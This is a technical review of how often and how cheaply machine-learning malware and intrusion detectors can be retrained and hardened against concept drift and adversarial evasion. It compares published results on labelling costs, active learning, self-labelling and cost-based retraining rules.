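One ordinary update removed most of the damage, and two other attack methods gave similar results. elShehaby and Matrawy explain that these attacks make small changes that push an input just across the detector's decision boundary, so when retraining moves the boundary, the same change may no longer be enough. They tested a very powerful attacker against a very simple form of retraining, reasoning that if retraining works in this case, it should work at least as well against a realistic intruder.

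The dataset probably made the result look better than it would be in practice. Different attacks ran on different days, so each update could introduce a new kind of attack and move the decision boundary further than a day's drift would on a normal network. Three days is also too short a period to show what happens over months.

The drops in F1 partly reflect errors unrelated to evasion, because the researchers also altered benign traffic. When the attacker's knowledge was up to date, the attack on the convolutional network lowered precision to 55%, while the detection rate stayed at 92%. Most of the drop in F1 came from false alarms, which an attacker trying to evade detection has no reason to cause. For the fully connected network, the detection rate fell from 100% to 50%, recovered to 90% the next day, and was 86% on the third, so an attacker with two-day-old knowledge still got 14% of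 the malicious traffic through.

elShehaby and Matrawy don't claim that network detectors are safe. They consider blind alterations the most practical attack, and they expect retraining to have little effect on these because the attacker never needed to know the detector. Apruzzese, Fass and Pierazzi (2024), in *When Adversarial Perturbations meet Concept Drift*, tested such alterations with real traffic from an organisation with more than 300 computers. They changed malicious packets without using any information about the detectors, then measured 48 detectors over periods of eight days and four years. The alterations lowered the detection rate when the detectors were also suffering from drift, but some of them backfired on the attacker. An intruder who gets no feedback cannot tell which result to expect.

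The Android results seem to directly contradict the network results. The Android attackers also used outdated knowledge, sometimes years old, yet ordinary active learning reduced white-box attack success only from 99.9% to 98.2%. One important difference is that REPLICANT could check each altered app against the current detector and keep adding code until it succeeded, whereas the network attacker had a single attempt, based on an old version of its target.

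Another experiment by McFadden and colleagues helps separate the effects. They trained REPLICANT on one unhardened detector and used it against another of the same design trained on different apps, which is roughly what an attacker faces after a retraining. With up to twenty tries per app, 96.6% of the malware evaded the second detector. When they instead prepared each app on the first detector and submitted it to the second without further changes, the lack of feedback reduced evasion to 59.4%.

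The rest of the gap may come from how much an attacker can change. The network attacks made small changes to feature values, whereas an Android attacker can keep adding code, which may move an app well past the decision boundary.

*Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) reports a second Android test, using apps from 2008 to 2020 and seven kinds of detector, none of them hardened. The researchers kept the attacks as current as the detectors by training a simple stand-in model on each detector's training data, designing an attack against the stand-in and applying the altered features to the real detector. Without updates, the detectors' accuracy under attack fell further as the gap between training and test years grew. Retraining on all the data up to a given year reduced this loss but did not eliminate it.

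This is weaker evidence than the REPLICANT experiment because the attack changed feature values without producing working apps, and some of the accuracy loss came from ordinary ageing and would have occurred without an attack. Accuracy under attack fell faster than normal accuracy in several comparisons, mainly those using permissions and similar features, but not in all of them. One of the two attack methods had almost no effect, but the study rightly does not count this as resistance, because rounding the attack's changes to valid feature values removed most of them.

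| Source | What the attacker changes | What the attacker knows | Effect of ordinary retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| elShehaby and Matrawy | Features of network traffic | Full details, one or two days old, with no feedback | Most of the damage disappears |
| McFadden and colleagues | Code added to Android apps | A strategy from the training period, with feedback on each attempt | Attack success barely falls |
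| *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* | Features of Android apps | The detector's current training data, with no feedback | The loss shrinks but remains |

These findings are compatible. Retraining helps when the attacker relies on precise but outdated knowledge and cannot test the result, as is true of many outsiders facing a network detector. Malware authors are often in a stronger position because they can run a copy of an antivirus product and check their files before releasing them. For Android malware, the evidence is clearly against substituting ordinary retraining for hardening.

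### Adding protection against one attack after another

A defender who learns of a new kind of attack could retrain the detector from scratch against every known attack, but this is slow. In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied a faster approach, in which the defender briefly trains the existing model further on each new attack. They worked with image classifiers, so their results are only a guide to what might work in security.

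They first define lasting protection. When a new attack appears, the model's performance may drop, but only to a certain level and for a limited grace period. By the end of that period, the defender must have adapted the model to meet a stricter standard against all attacks known so far.

Training only on the newest attack fails the second requirement, because neural networks often lose old knowledge, including resistance to earlier attacks, when they learn from new data. Dai and colleagues hardened a model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, against an attack that limits the total change to an image. The model classified 69.7% of the images correctly under this attack, but only 2.1% under a second attack that slightly warps the image. Further training on the warping attack raised that second figure to 54.5% but lowered accuracy under the original attack to 45.5%. Training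 next on an attack that changes each pixel by a small amount reduced accuracy under warping to 11.2%.

Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\text{penalty} = \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\;\max_{x' \in C(x_i)} \left\| h(x') - h(x_i) \right\|_2$$

Here x_i is one of m training images, C(x_i) is the set of altered versions that the attack allows, and h is the model's raw output before it chooses a category. The penalty measures how far the attack can move that output, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Ordinary hardening mainly trains the model to answer correctly under attack, while the penalty also discourages large changes in its raw output.

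The reasoning is that if neither of two attacks can move the model's output very far, the model cannot do much worse under one than under the other. Dai and colleagues prove that the difference in average loss is at most a constant times the sum of the two movements, plus a term for sampling error. This bound doesn't guarantee protection against an unknown attack, because training can only reduce the movement caused by known ones. In practice, a model trained with the penalty against the first attack alone classified 48.2% of the images correctly under warping, compared with 2.1% without the penalty. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, and the initial training took about twice as long.

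They then introduced four attacks one at a time, ending with one that shifts an image's colours. The table shows the share of images the final model classified correctly under whichever of the four attacks was worst for each image.

| Training method | Worst-case accuracy | Hours for the final training |
|---|---|---|
| Update on the newest attack only | 2.5% | 3.1 |
| The same, with the penalty | 19.2% | 4.2 |
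| Update on a mix of old and new attacks | 29.4% | 2.3 |
| The same, with the penalty | 34.9% | 3.4 |
| Update on the worst attack for each image | 36.0% | 8.5 |
| Retrain from scratch on the worst attack for each image | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Including old attacks in each update mattered more than the penalty. Updating with both came within three percentage points of full retraining in about an eighteenth of the time. A faster way of training from scratch, using one randomly chosen attack at a time, took 13.2 hours and reached 30.8%. But on two other image collections, training from scratch gave better results than updating, and Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is best in general.

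In the Android result, new pieces of code raised attack success from 8.7% to 91.3%, so a detector that already resisted some unfamiliar alterations would be valuable. But the image attacks make only small changes, and malware authors aren't limited to small changes. The images also stayed the same while the attacks changed, so the updates were never tested against drift in the data. In security, defenders would also have to discover and reproduce each new attack before they could train against it.

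## What does a round of retraining cost, and how far can the bill be cut?

Among the regimes that McFadden and colleagues compared, only updating and hardening every month kept Android detectors both reasonably current and hard to evade. The cost of each round includes analysts' time to label new files, computing to train the model, and staff time to test the new detector and install it wherever the old one runs. Hardening adds the work of generating altered samples. Any loss of accuracy also matters, because a hardened detector that misses more ordinary malware leaves its users worse protected.

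### What a label costs

*SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a typical analyst can review about 80 samples a day, or one every six minutes in an eight-hour day. At that pace, one analyst needs just over six working days to label 500 samples, which is more than a quarter of their working time if the detector needs that many labels every month.

Antivirus verdicts from VirusTotal cost much less, but they can take weeks or several months to settle. Automated analysis is slow too. According to *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025), sandboxes cannot keep up with the number of files people submit each day, so files wait in long queues, and human analysts are even scarcer.

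A defender who relies on cheap labels can retrain now, with some labels wrong, or wait for better labels and run an outdated detector meanwhile. Amalapuram and colleagues suggest a compromise. Their detector stores past examples and trains on them again at every update, so a wrong label in the store harms the detector repeatedly. They therefore keep new samples out of the store for one, three or eleven months, until the labels are more reliable.

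### Hardening a Windows detector every month

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) measured how much hardening adds to the cost of a monthly update. The study used Windows malware from March to December 2024, except June. In each test month, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

Their detector, AdvDA, turns each file into a picture and classifies it with an image-recognition network. The old data was a fixed set of labelled files, with malware from March to May. Each month the researchers labelled 500 randomly chosen new files, retrained the detector on the old data and these 500, and tested it on the following month's malware. They did this five times, discarding the previous month's 500 each time. With fewer than 500 labels, the cut-off needed for a low false positive rate was so close to 1 that the detector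 flagged almost nothing.

AdvDA is designed to get more out of those few labels. Its training minimises

$$L_{\text{old}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_2\,\Omega$$

where L_old and L_new are the classification losses on the old and new files. Ω measures how well a helper network can tell old files from new ones by looking at the detector's internal numbers. If the helper cannot tell them apart, the detector is representing old and new files in the same way, so what it learned from the old labels should also apply to the new files. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ were 0.5 and 0.02.

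To harden the detector, Li and colleagues trained the updated model further on files altered by two very different attacks. The feature-space attack has full access to the detector and slightly changes every pixel of the picture, by up to 2 in one version and up to 8 in another, on a scale of 0 to 255. A picture changed this way would not normally correspond to a working program. The problem-space attack, MalGuise, changes the program itself by rerouting some of its internal calls through added code that has no effect. It has access only to the detector's score for each attempt.

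The researchers compared nine versions of the detector. One was not hardened, six were hardened in feature space and two in problem space. The table leaves out the three versions hardened against the larger pixel changes. Its figures are averages over the five test months and three cut-offs, with false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

| Hardening | Hours per update | Detection rate, no attack | Success of small pixel changes | Success of larger pixel changes | Success of MalGuise |
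|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 70.3% | 100% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Pixel changes, new files only | 0.71 | 68.4% | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% |
| Pixel changes, old and new files | 0.90 | 66.6% | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
| The same, with a different attack on the old files | 1.08 | 69.0% | 3.7% | 86.7% | 11.6% |
| MalGuise, new files only | 0.76 | 70.0% | 100% | 100% | 5.1% |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 18.40 | 31.3% | 100% | 100% | 3.2% |

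In the 1.08-hour version, the attack on the old files is designed to change the detector's answer as much as possible, whether or not the new answer is wrong. This took extra computation and did not clearly improve resistance, although it reduced accuracy less than the 0.90-hour version did.

Most of the time in the last row went to running MalGuise on the old files, which took 17.66 of the 18.40 hours even with 30 copies of the attack running in parallel. The old training data contained about 3,060 malicious files, while each month's new batch of 500 files contained far fewer and took only 0.51 hours to attack. Training took about a quarter of an hour in both MalGuise versions. The hours for the hardened versions apparently leave out the ordinary update that each one starts from, which would add 0.24 hours.

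The most expensive version also had a detection rate 32 to 44 percentage points lower than the unhardened detector's, depending on the cut-off. On average, it would miss 687 out of 1,000 undisguised malicious files, compared with 297 for the unhardened detector. Li and colleagues explain that MalGuise's changes are specific to each program, so the altered old files resembled neither ordinary old malware nor the new malware. The loss was probably worse because the altered files replaced the original malware in the training set. McFadden and colleagues added altered apps to the originals and saw a much smaller drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues did not test whether keeping the originals would have avoided the loss.

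For pixel changes, by contrast, attacking the old files was worth the time. It reduced attack success from 28.6% to 3.2% and added less than 15 minutes of computation. Pixel changes that fool the detector on one file tend to work on others, so the resistance it learned from old files carried over to new ones.

Protection against larger pixel changes reduced accuracy more. The versions trained on larger changes let through between 12.1% and 79.5% of attacks of that size, but they detected only 57.5% to 60.1% of malware when there was no attack. Computing time was about the same, so in this case the only drawback of stronger protection was more missed malware.

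### Why hardening against one attack did not stop the other

The two versions hardened with MalGuise remained completely vulnerable to pixel changes. Hardening against pixel changes didn't reliably help against MalGuise, which succeeded between 10.2% and 15.0% of the time against the six versions, compared with 12.9% against the unhardened detector.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the changes. The feature-space attack spreads tiny changes over the whole picture, while MalGuise makes larger changes in a few places. A detector that has learned to ignore a faint disturbance everywhere can still react to a new block of code, and the reverse is also true. Defenders would therefore have to train against both attacks to protect against both. Li and colleagues suggest running two separately hardened detectors and raising an alarm if either flags a file. That would require two hardening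 runs and produce the false alarms of both detectors.

MalGuise evaded AdvDA only 12.9% of the time even when AdvDA had not been hardened, but it evaded MalConv, an older detector that reads a file's raw bytes, more than 90% of the time. Li and colleagues think the image network smooths over small local changes. If so, the choice of model did more to stop this attack than hardening did, without adding to the monthly bill.

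To compare the versions fairly, the researchers attacked only malware that all nine detected, which left between 54 and 541 files per test. These were the easiest files to recognise, so attacks on other malware might succeed more often. The difference between the 5.1% and 3.2% attack success rates is also smaller than the variation from month to month. If the rates did apply to all detected malware, the unhardened detector would catch about 61 of every 100 malicious files disguised with MalGuise, and the version hardened on new files would catch 66. The version hardened on old and new files, which was the most expensive, would catch only 30, even though it was built to stop this attack.

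### The bill for a year

The table below shows what twelve monthly updates would cost at these rates. The last column assumes ten minutes per label, a slower pace than the estimate of 80 labels a day, to allow more time for difficult files and record-keeping.

| Hardening | Machine-hours | Labels | Analyst-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Small pixel changes | 8.5 to 13.0 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
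| MalGuise, new files only | 9.1 | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 221 | 6,000 | 1,000 |

Every row needs the same number of labels because hardening requires no extra ones. At 80 files a day, the labelling would take 75 working days, or 600 hours, far more than the computing time in any row. In the last row, computation would be the larger expense only if an hour of machine time cost more than about four and a half times as much as an hour of an analyst's time. In the other rows, the machine time is negligible.

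A machine-hour here means an hour on a computer with one Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card and enough processors to run 30 attacks in parallel. A team that could run only one attack at a time would wait much longer. If the work divided evenly, each monthly round of the version that needs the most machine-hours would take about three weeks, and the detector would be nearly a month old when it was ready.

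A defender could save most of that time by attacking the old files once and reusing the altered copies for the rest of the year, which would cut the yearly total from 221 hours to about 26. But the detector changes with every update, so the old copies might not reveal its current weaknesses. Li and colleagues generated new copies each time.

The table leaves out testing, rollout and the harm done by missed malware. It may also understate the cost of false alarms. The benign files in the study had no dates, so the researchers assumed that benign software doesn't change. But new programs appear all the time, and some would trigger alarms that analysts have to investigate.

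### Cheaper attacks, and a test before release

Since most of the 221 hours went on generating altered files, a faster attack would help. Ioannou, Christophorou and colleagues, in *Adaptive active-defense hardening of ML-based NIDS against RL-driven adversaries*, compared the costs of four attack programs for network intrusion detectors. Like REPLICANT, the programs learn by trial and error, but they change the features of network traffic directly. The researchers built them into a loop that alternates attacks with retraining:

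1. An attack program learns to alter malicious traffic until the current detector classifies it as benign.
2. The system collects the alterations that worked and retrains the detector on them, together with the original training data and some extra benign traffic.
3. It tests the retrained detector on ordinary traffic and on altered traffic that it kept out of training.
4. If the new detector passes both tests, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the old one stays in use.

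Before retraining, the attacks reduced every detector's F1 for malicious traffic to zero. Accuracy stayed high because most of the traffic was benign. After retraining, the best detector had an F1 of 1.0.

The attack program that needed the least energy and time did as much damage as the most demanding one, while using about a fifteenth of the energy and time. A defender who has to repeat the attack at every update would save a lot by using it. However, the least demanding attack is not necessarily the best one to train on, as the weak protection from hardening with APG showed. Before switching to a less demanding attack, a defender should check that the resulting detector also resists the more demanding ones.

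Ioannou and colleagues present their results as evidence from a controlled experiment, not as proof that the system would work on a company's network. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the test on a second dataset and when they limited the changes to features an attacker could plausibly control. Even so, a perfect F1 suggests the test was easier than real traffic would be.

The tests in step 3 also need labeled files, and those files can't be used for training. Suppose a team tests a new detector on 100 malicious files and it catches 70. Because of sampling error, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 61% to 79%, so a drop of five points could easily go unnoticed. Measuring the rate to within three points takes about 900 malicious files. To check a false positive rate of 0.5%, the team needs thousands of benign files, since 1,000 would produce only about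 five false alarms. A team that labels 50 files a month could not run such a test on its new labels alone.

### Choosing which files to label

Labels account for most of the cost of retraining, so most attempts to reduce it focus on using fewer labels. Active learning does this by selecting which files the analyst labels. A simple rule, used in McFadden and colleagues' monthly updates, is to pick the files whose classification is least certain. Other rules pick files that differ from one another, so that the analyst doesn't label fifty near-copies of the same program.

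*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared eight selection rules. The Windows test used 1.5 million files from the two releases of EMBER and updated the detector every month. The Android test used 137,500 apps from January 2020 to June 2022 and updated the detector every quarter. The table shows average F1, out of 100, for a random forest with a false positive rate of 1%. The BADGE rule favours files that would change the model a lot and that differ from one another.

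| New files labelled | Windows | Android |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| 1%, chosen at random | 76.7 | 78.0 |
| 1%, least certain | 68.3 | 78.4 |
| 1%, BADGE | 78.3 | 80.1 |
| 10%, chosen at random | 86.5 | 81.4 |
| 10%, least certain | 90.4 | 83.6 |
| 10%, BADGE | 90.3 | 84.4 |
| All | 91.4 | 86.1 |

With 10% of the labels, BADGE achieved about 96% of the improvement from full labelling on Windows and about 79% on Android. A linear model on the Android data scored slightly higher with BADGE's 10% than with all the labels (86.3 against 85.4). The Windows gains look larger than they would in normal use because EMBER's 2018 release contains harder malware, which hurts a detector that never retrains.

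Random selection achieved much of the saving. On Windows, a random 10% of the files gave four-fifths of the possible improvement. With only 1%, choosing the least certain files was much worse than choosing at random. Minnei and colleagues explain that a very small batch can be unrepresentative, for instance because it consists mostly of benign or unusual files. At 1%, CoreSet, one of the variety-based rules, left the detector slightly worse than no retraining on both datasets. A team that can label only a few files should therefore compare its selection rule with random choice before relying on it.

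The same 90% saving in labels can leave very different amounts of work. A tenth of the Windows files is nearly 150,000 labels, or about 1,900 days of work for an analyst who labels 80 a day. A tenth of the Android apps is 13,750 labels, or 172 days of work spread over two and a half years. Few teams could handle the Windows files without automated labels.

Another way to need fewer labels is to request them only when something seems to have changed. *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that monitors, without labels, which features a network detector relies on. It requests labels and retrains the detector only when that pattern shifts. How well such alarms work affects when to retrain as much as it affects the cost of labelling.

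### Training on the detector's own labels

Self-labelling needs no analyst. The detector classifies the new files, and the developers retrain it on its most confident classifications as if they were correct. This is a form of semi-supervised learning, which trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Piet and colleagues also use self-labelling for prompt filters.

Retraining a detector on its own labels can reinforce its mistakes. If it confidently classifies a new malware family as benign, retraining makes it more confident, and it then labels more of that family as benign the following month. Researchers call this self-poisoning. It is most likely when drift is strong, which is also when the detector most needs updating.

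When Minnei and colleagues used self-labelling alone, the results were usually worse than with no retraining. The Windows F1 fell from 66.3 to 60.9 at best, and to about 56 when they accepted the detector's labels for 80% of the new files. On Android, the random forest's F1 fell from 78.1 to between 75.0 and 78.0.

Alam and colleagues got better results with ADAPT, which accepts the detector's labels more selectively. They noticed that drift reduces a detector's confidence about malware much more than its confidence about benign apps. With a single strict cut-off, the detector would therefore label plenty of benign apps and very little new malware. ADAPT uses a separate cut-off for each class and adjusts it every month:

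$$\tau_{\text{new}} = \lambda\mu + (1-\lambda)\tau$$

Here τ is the starting cut-off for the class, μ is the detector's average confidence in the files it assigned to that class this month, and λ sets how strongly the cut-off follows that average. If the starting cut-off for malware is 0.9, the average confidence has dropped to 0.7 and λ is 0.5, the new cut-off is 0.8. More malware then qualifies for retraining, though more of the labels may be wrong.

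ADAPT takes two further steps to limit the damage from wrong labels. It creates extra training examples by replacing some of a file's feature values with those of other files in the same class, and keeps each one only if the detector still gives it the original label. It also blends pairs of examples and their labels, which makes the detector less prone to overconfidence.

The table shows average monthly F1. XGBoost builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

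| Data and model | Never retrained | ADAPT, no new labels | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android 2020–2021, Drebin features, XGBoost | 44.9 | 57.1 | 68.3 |
| Android 2013–2018, APIGraph features, neural network | 57.0 | 76.8 | 89.0 |
| Windows 2018, XGBoost | 92.3 | 93.5 | 93.1 |
| Windows 2018, random forest | 86.3 | 86.2 | 87.1 |

On Android, ADAPT closed half to two-thirds of the gap between no retraining and retraining on true labels, and it lowered the false positive rate in both rows. In the third row, it did slightly better than retraining on true labels, which is possible because the detector in the last column did not use the extra and blended examples.

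These results conflict less with those of Minnei and colleagues than they seem to. Their Windows test used a random forest, and ADAPT did not improve a random forest on Windows data either. ADAPT's large gains came with other models and on Android data.

ADAPT still needs some labels for choosing its settings. Alam and colleagues tried 200 combinations and scored them on labelled files from the months after the training period. In the 2020–2021 Android test, that took 11,326 labelled apps, which would be about 142 days' work for one analyst. This work is done only once, unless the settings stop working as the malware changes. For Windows, they reused settings from a different dataset and ADAPT still improved XGBoost, so a team may be able to reuse another team's settings.

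Combining an analyst with self-labelling works better than self-labelling alone. Minnei and colleagues have the analyst label a small batch, retrain the detector, and then let it label some of the remaining files. Its labels are more reliable by then because it has learned something about the new malware. Adding them helped when the analyst labelled less than about 2% of the files. When the analyst labelled more, the analyst's labels were usually enough, and the detector's labels mostly added errors.

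### Fewer labels from the start

SEED is designed to reduce labelling in the initial training data as well as in the updates. Amalapuram and colleagues label only 20% of the files from the first months. For each unlabelled file, SEED finds a labelled file that the model represents similarly and trains the model to classify both the same way. After that, an analyst labels 100 files a month. SEED picks half from the files closest to known benign examples and half from those closest to known malicious ones, because picking the most unusual files produced mostly benign ones.

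The comparison method is the approach behind HCC, one of the Android detectors in the REPLICANT tests. The score is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, averaged over the later months. It runs from 0 to 1 and doesn't depend on a particular cut-off.

| Dataset | SEED, 20% of early labels | HCC approach, 20% | HCC approach, all early labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows (BODMAS) | 0.810 | 0.613 | 0.795 |
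| Android, 2019–2021 | 0.855 | 0.780 | 0.879 |
| Android, 2012–2018, APIGraph features | 0.930 | 0.948 | 0.958 |

With few early labels, SEED did much better on the first two datasets and slightly worse on the third. HCC learns from labelled pairs of files that belong together or apart, so it performs worse when most labels are missing. Amalapuram and colleagues suggest that APIGraph's grouping of similar functions makes up for the missing labels.

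More monthly labels didn't clearly help SEED on the Windows data. It scored 0.793 with 50 labels a month and 0.777 with 200, a difference well within the variation between the three repeated runs. An analyst using SEED could have labeled a quarter as many samples with no measurable loss.

*HYDRA* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger saving for Android. It represents an app by the structure of its code, meaning the steps inside each function and the calls between functions, because malware authors find this harder to change than a list of permissions. During each monthly update, it pulls old and new apps of the same class together in its internal representation. It uses labels it predicts itself for this grouping but trains the final classifier only on true labels, which limits the harm from wrong predictions.

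Chen and colleagues report that HYDRA needs up to 87.5% fewer labels than earlier methods. That figure comes from comparing HYDRA with DREAM, another method for adapting to drift, on apps from 2013 to 2015. In the median month, HYDRA missed 39% of the malware with 50 labels, while DREAM missed 41% with 400. The table shows the average share of malware missed in both test periods.

| Method and labels per month | 2013–2015 | 2017–2022 |
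|---|---|---|
| HYDRA, 50 | 38.7% | 32.8% |
| HYDRA, 400 | 33.3% | 28.4% |
| HCC, 50 | 40.5% | 38.2% |
| HCC, 400 | 33.9% | 35.7% |
| DREAM, 50 | 54.5% | 44.4% |
| DREAM, 400 | 40.5% | 26.7% |

The saving depends heavily on the period and on which method HYDRA is compared with. In the earlier period, HCC with 50 labels did as well as DREAM with 400, so most of the 87.5% saving reflects how badly DREAM performed there. HCC needed about 100 labels to match HYDRA with 50. In the later period, DREAM with 400 labels missed less malware than HYDRA did with either label budget, but its false positive rate was 1.33%, against about 0.6% for HYDRA. HYDRA beat HCC in that period even when HCC had eight times as many labels.

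An analyst who labels 80 files a day would spend seven or eight days a year providing 50 labels a month, and 60 days providing 400. HYDRA needs little computing time by comparison. Extracting the code structure took about an hour per 100,000 apps, and each monthly update finished within minutes on one large graphics card. But a detector that misses a third of all malware is still poor protection. Moving from 50 to 400 labels a month would catch roughly another 4 to 5 malicious apps in every 100, and an organisation that suffers badly from each infection might be willing to pay for the extra 52 days.

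### Do cheap updates resist evasion?

Minnei, Alam, Amalapuram, Chen and their colleagues measured the label savings above on malware as collected. In their main experiments, they did not alter it to evade the updated detectors. Chen and colleagues came closest to doing so when they erased the features of randomly chosen blocks of code. Erasing half the blocks raised the share of missed malware from 39.5% to 64.5%. A real attacker would choose what to change, so this test gives little evidence of how well HYDRA would detect malware altered to evade it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could evade HYDRA.

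These detectors would probably be easy to evade, since active learning without hardening barely hindered the attackers in McFadden and colleagues' tests. Using labels more efficiently would not change what the detector learns about disguised malware.

A defender could add hardening to an update that uses few labels without paying for more. In Li and colleagues' tests, hardening on the new files alone lowered the MalGuise attack's success rate from 12.9% to 5.1% and left the detection rate almost unchanged. It added about half an hour to each update. But they used 500 labels a month, and a batch of 50 contains far fewer malicious files to alter for hardening. If one app in ten is malicious, a random batch of 50 would contain about five.

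Self-labelling could supply more malicious files, but combining it with hardening is risky. If the detector wrongly labels a benign program as malware, the hardening step creates many altered copies of that program with the same wrong label. If a malicious app is disguised so well that the detector confidently labels it benign, the next update trains the detector to accept that disguise.

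## When is retraining worth its cost?

Providing 500 labels for each monthly update takes an analyst about 600 hours a year. Updating every other month would halve that time but leave outdated detectors in use for longer. Žliobaitė, Budka and Stahl argued in 2015 that an update should be judged like an investment, by whether it returns more than it costs. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) uses the same principle.

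The simplest policy is to retrain on a fixed schedule, such as once a month. Under drift-triggered retraining, the team retrains when a monitor detects a change in the inputs or the detector's errors. Under cost-based retraining, the team retrains when it estimates that keeping the current detector would cost more than updating it.

### A simple rule for a fixed schedule

The following rule is an illustration, not a finding from a security study. Suppose each update costs c, and weekly losses from errors grow by g for every week since the last update. Only losses above those of a freshly trained detector count, because retraining cannot remove the rest. After t weeks the weekly loss is gt, so the losses over an interval of T weeks add up to about gT²/2. Adding the cost of one update and dividing by T gives the average weekly cost:

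$$A(T) = \frac{c}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}$$

The first term falls as the interval gets longer and the second rises. Their sum is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + g/2, is zero:

$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2c}{g}}$$

If an update costs 20,000 dollars and weekly losses grow by 400 dollars each week, the best interval is 10 weeks.

| Weeks between updates | Retraining, per week | Losses, per week | Total, per week |
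|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| 14 | 1,429 | 2,800 | 4,229 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| 50 | 400 | 10,000 | 10,400 |

Rough estimates of c and g are good enough, because the total cost changes little near its minimum. For example, updating every 14 weeks costs only 6% more than updating every 10 weeks.

If hardening doubles the cost of an update to 40,000 dollars, the best interval between updates becomes about 14 weeks. The average cost rises to about 5,660 dollars a week, roughly 86,000 dollars a year more than without hardening. Hardening would pay for itself if it prevented more than that in evasion losses. Doubling is a pessimistic assumption, since most of the hardened versions Li and colleagues tested added little to the cost of an update.

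### When losses don't grow steadily

The rule is least reliable when an attacker causes a sudden jump in losses. Suppose an attacker finds a disguise two weeks after an update that adds $5,000 a week to losses. Waiting eight weeks for the next scheduled update would cost $40,000, twice the price of retraining immediately.

But an emergency update helps only if it stops the attack. In McFadden and colleagues' Android tests, ordinary monthly updates barely hindered the attackers. If the update prevented a tenth of the losses, the team would spend 20,000 dollars to save 4,000. The team would do better to harden the detector against the new disguise or write a signature for it. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* also considers alerting staff or returning to an earlier version of the model, each of which has its own cost.

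The team also needs examples of the new attack. *FARM* (2026), a system that sorts malware into families, retrains only after collecting at least 100 files from a new family, because a handful might not represent the family. Until then, it uses a faster method that adapts to a few examples.

Often the team doesn't know whether anything has changed, since a few extra missed files could be chance. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026) recommends retraining when the probability of a real shift exceeds the cost of an unnecessary update divided by the loss from ignoring a real shift. In the example, that threshold is $20,000 divided by $40,000, or 50%, so the team should retrain if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. If the attack would cost $160,000 by the next scheduled update, the threshold would fall to 12.5%. The paper also suggests assuming a higher probability of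 change in turbulent periods, which for a security team might mean the weeks after a new attack tool becomes public.

Losses can also stay low for months. Saul and colleagues' Windows detector held up for about eight months, so retraining it every ten weeks would have meant paying for three updates with little benefit. A more general rule, which applies as long as weekly losses never fall between updates, is to retrain when the current week's loss reaches the average weekly cost since the last update, including the price of an update. In the original example, both amounts are 4,000 dollars in week ten.

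It would be a mistake to wait until a single week's loss exceeds the price of an update. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) proposes a one-step rule that compares the cost of retraining with the expected loss from waiting one more period. Applied weekly to the example, this rule would delay the update for 50 weeks and raise the average weekly cost to 10,400 dollars. It works better when losses jump, because one period's loss may then be large enough to justify an update.

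All of these rules require an estimate of current losses, which security teams often lack until reliable labels arrive.

### Retraining when a monitor detects drift

A monitor that uses only the inputs avoids part of this problem. In *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, Mishra and Stamp (2025) tested one on 23,380 Android malware files from five families, dated from 2008 to 2020. They sorted each family's files by date and split them into batches of 50. The monitor groups the files of two neighbouring batches into clusters and measures how compact and well separated the clusters are. If this measure changes by more than 0.05 from one pair of batches to the next, the system retrains the classifier.

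The monitor triggered 256 trainings, 39.5% fewer than the 423 required when retraining at every batch. The reduction ranged from 31% to 49% for individual families. Average accuracy fell by less than 1%.

*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares this monitor with two others on the same five families. One draws a boundary around the files in a batch and checks whether the proportion of files outside it changes in later batches. The other tests statistically whether two neighbouring batches come from the same distribution. The table shows the results for a neural network, averaged over 20 pairings of families.

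| When the classifier was retrained | Accuracy | Trainings saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | all but the first |
| At every batch | 96.7% | none |
| When the clusters changed | 94.8% | about 58% |
| When the share of outliers changed | 94.9% | about 65% |
| When the statistical test found a difference | 93.8% | about 69% |

With the outlier monitor, the share of wrong answers rose from 3.3% to 5.1%, so a loss of accuracy that looks small meant about 50% more errors. The researchers acknowledge that they tuned the classifiers on the test files. They also chose the monitors' settings from those that gave the best trade-offs on these files, so a team setting up a monitor in advance would probably do worse.

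In both studies, the classifiers distinguished one malware family from another, not malware from benign software. The monitors also received files already sorted by family, and in practice someone would have to sort them first. Neither study altered malware to evade the classifiers. An attacker might also try to manipulate the monitor.

Both studies measured savings by the number of models trained and did not estimate the cost of labels. In the earlier study, each training used 25 new files from the monitored family, so the 167 skipped trainings could save 4,175 labels. At 80 labels a day, that is about 52 days of work, which is worth far more than the computing time for such small models. But the saving would largely disappear if an analyst had to identify the family of every file for the monitor.

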